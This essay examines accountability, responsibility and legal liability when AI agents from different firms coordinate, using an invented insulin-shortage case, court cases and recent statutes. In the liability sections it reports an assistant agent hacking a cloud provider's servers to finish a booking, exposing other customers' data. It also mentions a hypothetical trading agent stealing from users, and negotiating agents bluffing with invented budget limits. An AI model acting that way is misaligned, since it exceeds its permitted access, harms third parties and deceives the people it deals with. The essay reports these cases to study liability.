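# Human institutions as the source of accountability for AI systems that coordinate with one another

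## Accountability, responsibility and legitimacy when machines coordinate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code. The provider is the company that builds the agent or the model inside it. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and can stop it (the "deployer" in the European Union's AI Act). Agents increasingly deal with one another. A machine-coordinated system is a set of automated systems whose joint result depends on how they respond to one another, with no person deciding each step.

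When AI systems that coordinate with one another harm someone, it can be hard to say who should answer for it. It is also unclear whether people have reason to accept such systems as rightful if nobody answers for the harm. Lawyers, political theorists and computer scientists disagree about both points, partly because "accountable", "responsible" and "legitimate" each have more than one meaning.

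### Three kinds of coordination

In the simplest arrangement, one firm directs every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. ServiceNow, a business software company, has an orchestrator agent that hands work to specialised agents in different departments. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has trialled agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. Mistakes still happen under singular governance. In one of the study's illustrations, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and a booking agent fills the gaps by assuming that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong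 airport. But a single management holds all the records and can correct the fault.

Agents of different firms can also interact through shared protocols, meaning message formats, platform terms or marketplace rules that bind every participant. In most current examples, one side is still human. Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within limits fixed beforehand. HappyRobot's agents agree freight rates for operators such as DHL, largely with human carriers. Agents that share a format can still interpret the same message differently, as Reid and colleagues show with a coffee order that gives a quantity of 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Each firm also keeps its own logs, and unless the firms have built a way to join them, nobody can reconstruct the exchange from end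 to end.

Coordination can also arise without a plan. Agents that watch the same prices or draw on the same stock will adjust to one another even if nobody has connected them. In one hypothetical case, many shopping agents might all switch to the cheapest insurer at once, drive up its price and then leave together for the next one. Reid and colleagues also cite a simulation in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture under neutral instructions. In most rounds the models quickly exhausted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulation is weak evidence about real markets, but it shows that the effect can occur without bad instructions. Unplanned coordination can occur on the open internet, between firms with a contract, or inside a single company.

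Few of the marketplaces, insurers, banks and startups that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had yet designed their agents to coordinate. Most ran their agents separately or in tightly scripted hand-offs, with coding the main exception.

### An invented example: nine days without insulin

The following case is invented, including its figures. It combines agents that meet through a protocol with an outcome that nobody planned.

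A pharmacy chain (firm A) instructs its ordering agent to avoid spoilage, so the agent orders most for the shops where deliveries arrive on time. A wholesaler (firm B) uses an allocation agent that divides scarce stock among shops in proportion to their recent orders. At a carrier (firm C), a human planner merges any delivery runs on which the vans travel half empty.

One week a van reaches a small town late. The ordering agent trims the town's order and raises those of neighbouring towns. The allocation agent registers lower demand and gives the town less stock. The van is now half empty, so the planner merges its run into a longer route. This makes the next delivery even later, and the ordering agent trims the order again. After a few rounds, the town receives no insulin for nine days. One patient ends up in hospital, and losses total €900,000.

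Both agents and the planner followed their instructions throughout. No one at any of the three firms chose the loop, and no one could see all of it. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, cite research on this pattern, in which feedback among agents causes harm even though each agent is bounded and well specified. They conclude that there is no legal infrastructure that assigns responsibility before the harm occurs, and that one is needed.

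### What it means to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum receives the account. A forum can be, for instance, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check, whereas in everyday use "accountable" is often just praise for an organisation that behaves openly and fairly. He was writing about the European Union, where critics complained of accountability deficits without agreeing on what one was.

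The relationship proceeds in stages, and the insulin case can illustrate each one. Suppose a health inspectorate raises the matter with the wholesaler.

1. The actor informs the forum. The wholesaler hands over its allocation records and, because something has gone wrong, its reasons as well.
2. The forum questions the actor. The inspectors ask why the agent had no minimum supply for a medicine that patients cannot go without, and they can challenge the answer.
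3. The forum passes judgement. It may find the wholesaler's conduct acceptable or condemn it.
4. The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, an order to change its practice or damage to its reputation.

Bovens uses "may" in the last stage because he requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, the actor is merely volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still obtain redress for people, and a forum can approve of an actor's conduct as well as condemn it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), which surveys the idea for computer scientists, lists four remedies from the literature on public services: putting the service right, punishing those responsible, compensating the victims and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. For the town, these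 could mean an emergency delivery, a fine, a payment to the patient and a minimum stock level in the allocation agent's instructions.

If all three firms published their logs, that would be transparency, which Bovens does not consider sufficient for accountability because no particular body would have to examine the logs. Consulting the town beforehand would not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Still, much of its practical value comes from the fact that actors often behave differently when they expect questions later.

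An actor may have to answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. He lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, which judge by different standards. A court would ask whether the wholesaler broke a legal duty. A medicines regulator would look at licence conditions. A patients' association might want to know why nobody telephoned the pharmacy. Bovens doubts whether groups like the association are full accountability forums, since they often lack the power to pass judgement or impose consequences.

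The reverse difficulty is the problem of many hands. A forum looks at a bad outcome and finds that dozens of people contributed to it, some of whom have since left. What an organisation does, in Bovens's phrase, often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four ways for a forum to proceed:

- treat the organisation itself as the actor;
- call its highest official to answer for everyone below;
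- hold any member answerable for the whole;
- judge each individual by his or her own contribution.

The first three strategies presuppose an organisation, which makes them hard to apply to the insulin case. Firms A, B and C have no common legal identity or chief, and they never joined anything that would make one of them answerable for the others. It is still possible to judge each contribution separately, but each looks reasonable on its own. Bovens devised his strategies for public bodies, so this difficulty is not a fault in his definition, but the definition cannot by itself identify the actor when harm arises between organisations.

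### Four senses of "responsible"

Identifying the actor usually involves deciding who was responsible, and that word also has several senses. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for the ship before anything went wrong. Whether he caused the loss, whether he deserves blame and whether a court can punish him are further questions that can have different answers.

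Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. A storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, and software for a shortage. In the insulin case, the late van, both agents and the planner were all causally responsible, but that alone doesn't make any of them blameworthy.

Philosophers commonly hold that people are morally responsible, and so can appropriately be blamed, only if they controlled what happened and knew, or at least could have known, what they were doing. The carrier's planner controlled the route but did not know that two agents were reacting to it. The wholesaler's managers chose the allocation rule months earlier, without this town in mind. Some philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody meets both conditions. Whether there is a gap in this case depends on what the managers should have foreseen, and reasonable people could disagree about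 that.

Legal responsibility exists where the law attaches a penalty or a duty to pay. It often follows moral blame, but it does not have to. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even without proof of fault.

Assigned responsibility comes from a rule that attaches it to a role before any harm occurs, whether or not the holder causes or foresees that harm. Hart's captain had something close to this, which Hart called role-responsibility. Cranefield and Oren make a related distinction between forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to see to a task, and backward-looking responsibility, a link between someone's behaviour and a failure. If a rule had made the wholesaler the guarantor of insulin supply in its region, the wholesaler would have had to act on the first day of the shortage, and an inspector would have known whom to call. The rule would not settle whether the wholesaler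 deserved blame. It might also be unfair, because the wholesaler had no control over the carrier's routes, so anyone who assigns responsibility this way needs to justify choosing that party.

### Accepted power and rightful power

Bovens treats legitimacy as at most an indirect effect of accountability, because people may trust an authority more if it has to explain itself. Legitimacy is a separate idea from accountability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of it.

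A power is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used this sense and traced such acceptance to tradition, faith in particular leaders or trust in legality. Researchers can measure it with surveys. A power is legitimate in the normative sense if it actually is rightful, by a standard that political theorists dispute. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that belief in a power is not enough to make it legitimate, and that it also matters whether the power can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. Legitimacy in either sense is different from justice. John Rawls held that a state could be legitimate and still unjust.

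Buchanan and Keohane (2006) observe in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that the rule of the road raises no issue of legitimacy, because its only function is coordination and people are unlikely to disagree over which side to drive on. World trade rules do raise one, because everyone may want some set of rules while different parties gain from different sets. Much machine coordination, such as two agents settling on a file format, is like the rule of the road. But software that divides scarce insulin among towns raises the same issue as the trade rules, because the towns may all want some rule for dividing it but gain from different ones.

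Buchanan and Keohane also use the World Bank to show that accountability is not enough for legitimacy. They write that the Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries, which could hold it to standards and penalize it for ignoring them. The people living under the Bank's policies had no assured part in this process, and nothing guaranteed that their interests would be duly considered. Strong accountability of this kind can even preserve an institution's defects. They argue that accountability to the wrong parties cannot make an institution legitimate, though they do not call the Bank illegitimate.

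LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, comes close to the opposite case. It was a benchmark interest rate, calculated by averaging the rates that a panel of banks submitted for each currency and borrowing period. An internal audit by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, records that neither submitting rates nor administering the benchmark was a regulated activity. In 2012, after evidence emerged that banks had tried to manipulate the rate, Martin Wheatley reviewed it for the British government and, as Out-Law reported, called for regulation that would allow fines and bans for misconduct. Mondaq's *The Future of LIBOR* notes that the review still found no noticeable decline in the benchmark's use, and that a clear majority of the market participants who responded wanted to keep it in some form.

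Some accountability did exist, because the FSA was already pursuing firms over attempted manipulation. Many users also had contracts tied to the rate, so their continued use of it is weak evidence that they approved of it. The consultation responses are better evidence, though they came from the market and not from ordinary borrowers. Even so, the benchmark remained widely accepted while the people who produced it did not have to answer to any regulator for that work.

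Both patterns could appear in the insulin case. The wholesaler might answer promptly to the pharmacy chain under their contract, and the two firms might settle their shares of the €900,000, while the patient has no forum. Or the townspeople might have been content with the supply system for years because the shelves were full. Buchanan and Keohane treat the terms of accountability as open to dispute: which standards apply, who may demand an account and whose interests that party represents. The firms could set those terms by contract, or a court could set them after the event. A governance body, meaning a standing human organisation with recognised power to make rules, investigate, judge or sanction, could set them beforehand. Some writers would leave part of this work to the machines. The open questions are who must answer for the nine days, to whom, and who decides that.

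## The view that existing law already puts a person behind every machine

On one view, courts can already identify who is responsible for the nine days. Software cannot own property, appear in court or pay damages, so whatever it does is the act of someone who built it, sold it or used it, and the victim can sue that person or company. The insulin case may be hard to prove, but on this view it does not require a new kind of institution.

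Judges have long dealt with harm that no person chose. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, gives two examples from American law. The keeper of an animal known to be dangerous must pay when it injures someone, and no court asks what the animal intended. Corporations have no minds, but courts convict them of crimes by combining what several employees knew, or by treating one employee's intention as the company's.

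Whoever deploys an agent decides how much freedom to give it and keeps the profit it makes. Making the deployer also pay for the harm the agent causes gives the deployer a reason to be careful. If courts accepted "the software did it" as an excuse, a company could escape liability for a task by automating it.

### Four routes from a machine to a person

Agency law covers one person acting for another. A principal must honour the deals that an agent makes within its authority. That authority is actual if the principal's instructions would lead a reasonable agent to believe it had permission, and apparent if the principal's behaviour leads an outsider to believe so. A firm that presents a purchasing bot as its buyer therefore has a weak case for disowning an order on the grounds that the bot paid too much. Broad instructions such as "negotiate the best available terms" widen the authority,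 so Gervais and Nay argue that more autonomy shifts risk towards the firm. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review.

Software may not be an agent in the legal sense. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of its user. The difference hardly matters for contracts, because the user has to honour the deal either way.

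Under **vicarious liability**, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI agents, treating an agent's standing instructions as its job description. But an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee. A delivery driver who speeds, for example, breaches a duty of care owed to other people. Software owes nobody a duty, so a court could apply the rule only by extending it to judge the software's conduct as if a person had done it.

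**Negligence** avoids the problem because it concerns the human's own conduct, such as choosing the task, testing the agent and limiting its access. The victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss of a foreseeable type. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that strange behaviour by an agent need not defeat such a claim, because only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it comes about. A company might never imagine that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people money. Some members of the working group behind the paper went further, suggesting that because everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, a company that deploys one has accepted that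 risk.

**Product liability** makes the producer of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, even without proof of negligence. American courts long refused to apply it to software, which they regarded as information, but that has begun to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker, caution that the court dismissed part of the case and did not decide whether the company was liable.

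The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts the best-known ruling for this view, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved travellers within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for what it had told him. The tribunal rejected this "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, because the chatbot was simply part of its website. The ruling shows that this defence is weak when one company runs one machine and a customer relies on it, but it does not deal with several companies whose machines react to one another.

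*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case that IMDA discusses, comes closer. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside price data, so a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades were anything but a gross error.

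A court did find a human mind behind a deal between machines, but that person knew nothing about the deal. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it followed fixed rules. IMDA regards it as an open question whether the court's reasoning would work for an agent that makes choices its programmer never considered.

### Intention without a mind

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, which seems awkward when an agent has no mind and its operator knew nothing of the act. Gervais and Nay reply that courts have never observed intentions directly. Courts infer intention from behaviour and use it to decide which promises count and how much blame to assign. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. A Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take the offer seriously.

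Gervais and Nay think that debates about AI go wrong by running three matters together:

- **Status** concerns whether something is a legal person, with rights and duties of its own.
- **Attribution** concerns whose act something was, and with what intention, for the purposes of a particular legal rule.
- **Governance** concerns the arrangements that manage risk and compensate victims, such as liability rules, regulation and insurance.

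The law can attribute intentions to a company even though a company has no mind. Similarly, a court could treat an agent's bluff in a negotiation as intentional deceit by the firm that deployed it, without giving the agent any legal standing. One objection is that this amounts to granting the agent legal personhood, a proposal that a later section discusses. Gervais and Nay answer that attribution works one legal rule at a time, leaves liability with a human or a company, and gives the software no right to sue or own anything.

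They propose five factors for deciding when to treat a machine's conduct as intentional:

1. **Autonomy and initiative.** How far did the behaviour go beyond what a human had directed?
2. **Goal persistence.** Did the system keep pursuing its objective when it met obstacles?
3. **Inducement of reliance.** Did its designers build it to win people's trust or emotional attachment?
4. **Opacity.** Can anyone reconstruct why it acted as it did? If not, requiring proof of a specific human intention could let everyone off.
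5. **Deployment context.** Was it working in a high-risk field such as finance or health care, or with children? If so, a lower threshold is appropriate.

A system could meet the threshold for a civil claim but not the one for a crime. Lee and colleagues note that no court has adopted the five factors as a test.

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a working web server while the researchers introduced missing files, blocked ports and other faults. Across 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. These were small tests under artificial conditions, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran them with little human steering.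 Still, they are relevant to foreseeability, because a firm that sends an agent to negotiate can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen bluffing.

Criminal law fits the view least well. Punishment normally requires a guilty mind, and Gervais and Nay reject the idea of punishing software. They would instead ask whether a person was reckless in deploying it, meaning that the person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead. Even in civil law, they do not claim that existing doctrine can stay exactly as it is. They expect that victims of opaque systems operating at scale will often be unable to prove specific negligence, so they suggest compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds.

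### What lawmakers have done so far

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues explain that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to the fault of others, and that the statute does not create strict liability.

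The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defects in AI systems that enter the EU market or go into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to put the directive into national law, and victims will have to sue under the national version. Agents that firms put into service earlier stay under the old rules. Under the directive, a court can order the producer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

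A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault by requiring courts, in some cases, to presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's behaviour unless the defendant showed otherwise. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Gervais and Nay call this a significant retreat, though they misdate it to early 2024. Someone who sues an operator for carelessness, rather than a producer for a defect, therefore still depends on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

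Singapore has so far preferred guidance to new liability rules. In January 2026 it launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, the framework advises organisations to limit an agent's powers beforehand, set checkpoints that require human approval, test and control the system throughout its life, and inform its users. It does not settle who pays when something goes wrong, though a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company does.

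IMDA's discussion paper, which followed in May, reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including academics, private practitioners and people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most thought the common law could deal with many cases, with some adaptation. They also expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations. Singapore's product liability law is narrow and does not cover losses caused by AI, so the group relied mainly on contract and negligence.

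On 1 October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access to a computer, and intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would make operators liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November.

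Supporters of the view can cite these measures as evidence that the law adapts without fundamental change. At a Senate hearing the day before the bill's announcement, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Someone can believe the old principles are sound and still think victims would lose too often under them.

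### Chains that cross companies

Most of these rules were written for a short chain, in which one company builds a system, another deploys it and somebody uses it. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan considers a longer one. Company X's agent receives a request, splits it into parts and hands one part to an agent built by company Y, which calls an agent built by company Z. The agents choose one another while the task is running, so no human has picked the combination. Srinivasan sees three problems.

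Product liability law has rules for goods made of parts. If a carmaker fits sound brakes badly, for example, the carmaker is usually liable and the brake supplier is not. These rules assume that somebody chose the parts before the product went on sale. If Company X's agent recruits agents from Companies Y and Z at run time, X never specified those parts, so a court would have to decide whether X "assembled" the resulting product. There is a reasonable argument that it did, because X designed its agent to recruit others and profits from the result. A builder likewise remains answerable for a house after leaving a foreman to choose the subcontractors. But no settled rule requires a court to accept the comparison.

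The second problem is broken authorisation. To hold a principal liable, a court must find that the principal authorised the agent to act, but a firm that deploys X's agent may not know that Z's agent exists. With human agents, courts usually resolve this by asking whether the principal allowed the agent to appoint others. Users of software rarely say whether they allow this, but a legislature could require them to. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* describes a draft bill that would bar providers of agents that operate computers for people from passing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent.

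Srinivasan also argues that AB 316 fails to identify which of the three companies loses the right to blame the AI. This seems to be a misreading. The statute covers every defendant who developed, modified or used AI, so all three would lose that right. The more serious gap is that each company could still argue that another was at fault.

Srinivasan considers the third problem, untraceable causes, the central one. Suppose each agent's output was harmless and the damage came from the combination. The victim must show what each company contributed, but agents often leave no record of what passed between them. Some of IMDA's working group thought this was an ordinary difficulty of evidence, which courts would learn to manage. Others thought it was uniquely difficult, because the code may be a trade secret, and even with full access an expert may be unable to say how much training data would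 have been enough to prevent the error. Srinivasan's main remedy is compulsory logging at every handoff, which a later section compares with other measures.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that corporate law holds a firm liable as a single entity, so nobody has to divide the blame among its employees, and suggests similar legal structures for groups of agents. This is a good precedent for agents that all belong to one company. But for X, Y and Z, somebody would first have to create an entity that answers for all three, and that entity would be a new institution.

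### Contracts that pass the risk along

Companies can settle many of these questions by contract. A contract might let a buyer cancel anything its purchasing agent ordered in the past week, or specify who pays if an agent misreads an order. IMDA's working group considered contracts an effective and efficient way to allocate risk in advance.

Contracts let a powerful company shift its risk to a weaker one. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers updated its commercial terms so that business customers are "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those customers may in turn write similar clauses for their own users. IMDA's working group worried that if every company in the chain did this, the burden would end up with the people least able to judge the risk or prevent it. Some countries limit such clauses, as Singapore does in its Unfair Contract Terms Act.

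A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. The insulin patient has no contract with the wholesaler's software provider, so the provider's terms cannot take away the patient's right to sue it. The patient also cannot enforce any promise the provider made to the wholesaler. The clauses mainly determine which company bears the final cost. This may affect the patient indirectly, because a successful claim may be worth very little if that cost falls on a small firm with little insurance.

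### The reply from joint and several liability

Joint and several liability is an old legal rule for harm with several causes. The victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide it among themselves.

Suppose the patient's own loss makes up €300,000 of the €900,000, and a court finds both the pharmacy chain and the wholesaler negligent, attributing a third of the blame to the chain and two thirds to the wholesaler. The patient can collect the full €300,000 from the wholesaler. The wholesaler then claims €100,000 from the chain. If the chain is bankrupt, the wholesaler bears that share too.

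This deals with much of Srinivasan's third problem, because the patient doesn't have to work out the shares. Courts have sometimes gone further. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired carelessly in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his.

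But both hunters had been careless, and joint and several liability only divides responsibility among parties who are already liable. IMDA's working group met the same difficulty in a hypothetical case. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has instructed it to ask before any high-impact action. The document with her details is unavailable because the cloud company that stores it is doing maintenance, so the agent hacks the company's servers and exposes other customers' data. Some of those customers suffer identity theft. The group considered what the model developer, the toolmaker, the seller of the assistant, the cloud company and Alice could each have done. It accepted that the break-in could still have happened even if all of them had taken reasonable care.

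Strict liability would close that gap. The group discussed making a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, share liability from the start. The victim could claim against any of them, or one named company could pay first and recover contributions from the rest. Some members welcomed this because it would spare victims a technical dispute. Others objected that a company that tested its agents thoroughly would face the same liability as one that didn't, and that open-ended risk would discourage firms from offering agents at all. The first objection is not decisive, since a careful company should have fewer accidents to pay for. The second is more serious, and the group considered capping damages and restricting strict liability to high-risk uses. In any of these forms, a legislature would have to assign responsibility to particular companies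 beforehand, which goes beyond finding the person whom existing law already puts behind the machine.

### The patient's lawsuit

The patient in the insulin case could sue the pharmacy chain, the wholesaler, the carrier or the providers of the two agents. The details of negligence law differ between countries, but the elements that IMDA lists are a reasonable guide.

The pharmacy chain is the most promising defendant. It sold insulin in the town and knew that some of its customers depended on it, so a court would probably find a duty of care. The patient would argue that a careful pharmacy does not let an agent cut orders for an essential medicine just to avoid spoilage. The chain would answer that it trimmed one order by a modest amount after a late delivery and did not know that the wholesaler's agent would treat this as a fall in demand. The result would depend largely on whether other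 careful pharmacies exempt essential medicines from such cuts. If few do, the claim would be weak.

A claim against the wholesaler faces an earlier obstacle, because the wholesaler has no direct relationship with the patient. IMDA's working group doubted that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its agent might affect. The patient can argue that a medicine wholesaler knows who depends on its deliveries. Even if that argument succeeds, sharing scarce stock in proportion to recent orders looks like a sensible rule unless the patient can show that the wholesaler should have foreseen the loop.

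The carrier is the easiest party to connect to a human decision. Its planner is an employee, so ordinary vicarious liability applies. But the carrier is probably also the hardest to blame, because competent planners merge half-empty runs.

The software providers would face product liability if the agents went into service after 9 December 2026. The patient would not have to prove carelessness, and courts applying the new directive must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use alongside the one in question. The patient could therefore argue that an ordering agent without any protection against feedback is defective. The provider would reply that its agent followed the pharmacy chain's instructions, and that the chain could have set a minimum order for insulin.

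Causation may be less of a problem than Srinivasan's account suggests. The three firms had fixed relationships, and no agent recruited another, so the choice of components and the chain of authority are both clear. If a court ordered all three firms to produce their records, an expert could probably reconstruct the loop and show that it would have stopped had any one firm acted differently.

The patient's claim is more likely to fail because no firm was at fault. The cut order is attributable to the pharmacy chain, the smaller allocation to the wholesaler and the merged run to the carrier. None of the firms needs to argue that the software did it, so a rule like AB 316 would not help the patient. Gervais and Nay's five factors would not help either, because a person could have done any of these things deliberately without doing wrong. If the court finds that every firm took reasonable care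 and that neither agent was defective, there is nobody to hold jointly and severally liable.

The patient's strongest claim may rest on what people knew after the shortage began. By the second day, someone at the pharmacy counter had seen the empty shelf. If that person told head office and head office did nothing for a week, the patient has an ordinary negligence claim in which the agents hardly matter. If the staff acted promptly, for instance by sending customers to the next town, but this patient could not make the journey, the claim would probably fail and the patient would bear the €300,000 loss.

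## The view that responsibility is lost among machines unless an institution assigns it

The patient in the insulin case could lose in court even though every link in the loop can be traced to a firm. Some philosophers and political theorists see a general problem in such cases. When many people and machines each contribute a little to a harm, nobody may meet the usual conditions for responsibility, however well a court investigates. They therefore think an institution has to name a responsible party before the harm occurs.

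### From many hands to learning machines

The argument was first made about governments. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses, arises among officials who contribute to a state's decisions. He thought that blaming the top official or the whole organisation distorts the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had acted voluntarily.

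In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argued that investigators can find more responsible individuals than they expect if they describe a failure narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody skipped a safety precaution at the well. Executives cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not foresee what a particular crew would do, because some kinds of mistake are common enough that any competent executive expects them. Thompson conceded, however, that even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm can still be greater than all the individual faults put together.

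The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she described it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. Legislators have since begun to remove some of these barriers. California no longer lets defendants blame the machine, and the new European directive makes producers pay for defects. Neither law does much about harm that many parties contribute to without any of them doing wrong.

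Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine goes on learning after its sale, there may be no one responsible for what it does. Normally, whoever controls a machine is responsible for what it does. If someone burns a house down while using a candle in the ordinary way, that person is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias imagines a lift that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day makes an executive wait on the 34th floor for half an hour and miss an expensive meeting. The lift isn't faulty, since anything that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The owner did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because he thinks it would be unjust to hold people responsible for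 what they could not control.

Manufacturers can predict such failures statistically, but Matthias dismisses this in a footnote because a given lift may make errors even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance. A manufacturer who knows the failure rate can still try to lower it, warn buyers and set money aside for claims. Matthias also notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. His argument is therefore much stronger for blame than for the duty to pay, although he deliberately discusses the two together.

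Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that the term covers several problems:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody is open to legitimate blame. This is the gap Matthias had in mind.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. The town's pharmacist, for example, could not tell the patient why the order had shrunk.
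- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, often because a private contractor wrote its software. The insulin case would include one if a health authority had bought the allocation agent.
- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. Nobody at the three firms had the task of checking that the town received its insulin.

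Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the culpability gap existed in bureaucracies and companies before machines could learn. A network of fairly simple programs can have it too. The insulin case supports this, because the loop would form even if neither agent learned anything.

### Do responsibility gaps matter?

The philosopher Peter Königs is not much troubled by responsibility gaps, a position that *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025) sets out but disputes. Königs asks why autonomous machines should create gaps at all, and why it would be bad if they did. He argues that a manufacturer, programmer or operator who was negligent, reckless or malicious is to blame however autonomous the machine was, so a gap can arise only where everyone behaved well. People would also still have a reason to prevent harm, which is the most natural worry about gaps, because they would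 still face blame if they were careless.

Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this without looking for someone to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm is either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry more that companies will build machines whose level of risk is morally unacceptable.

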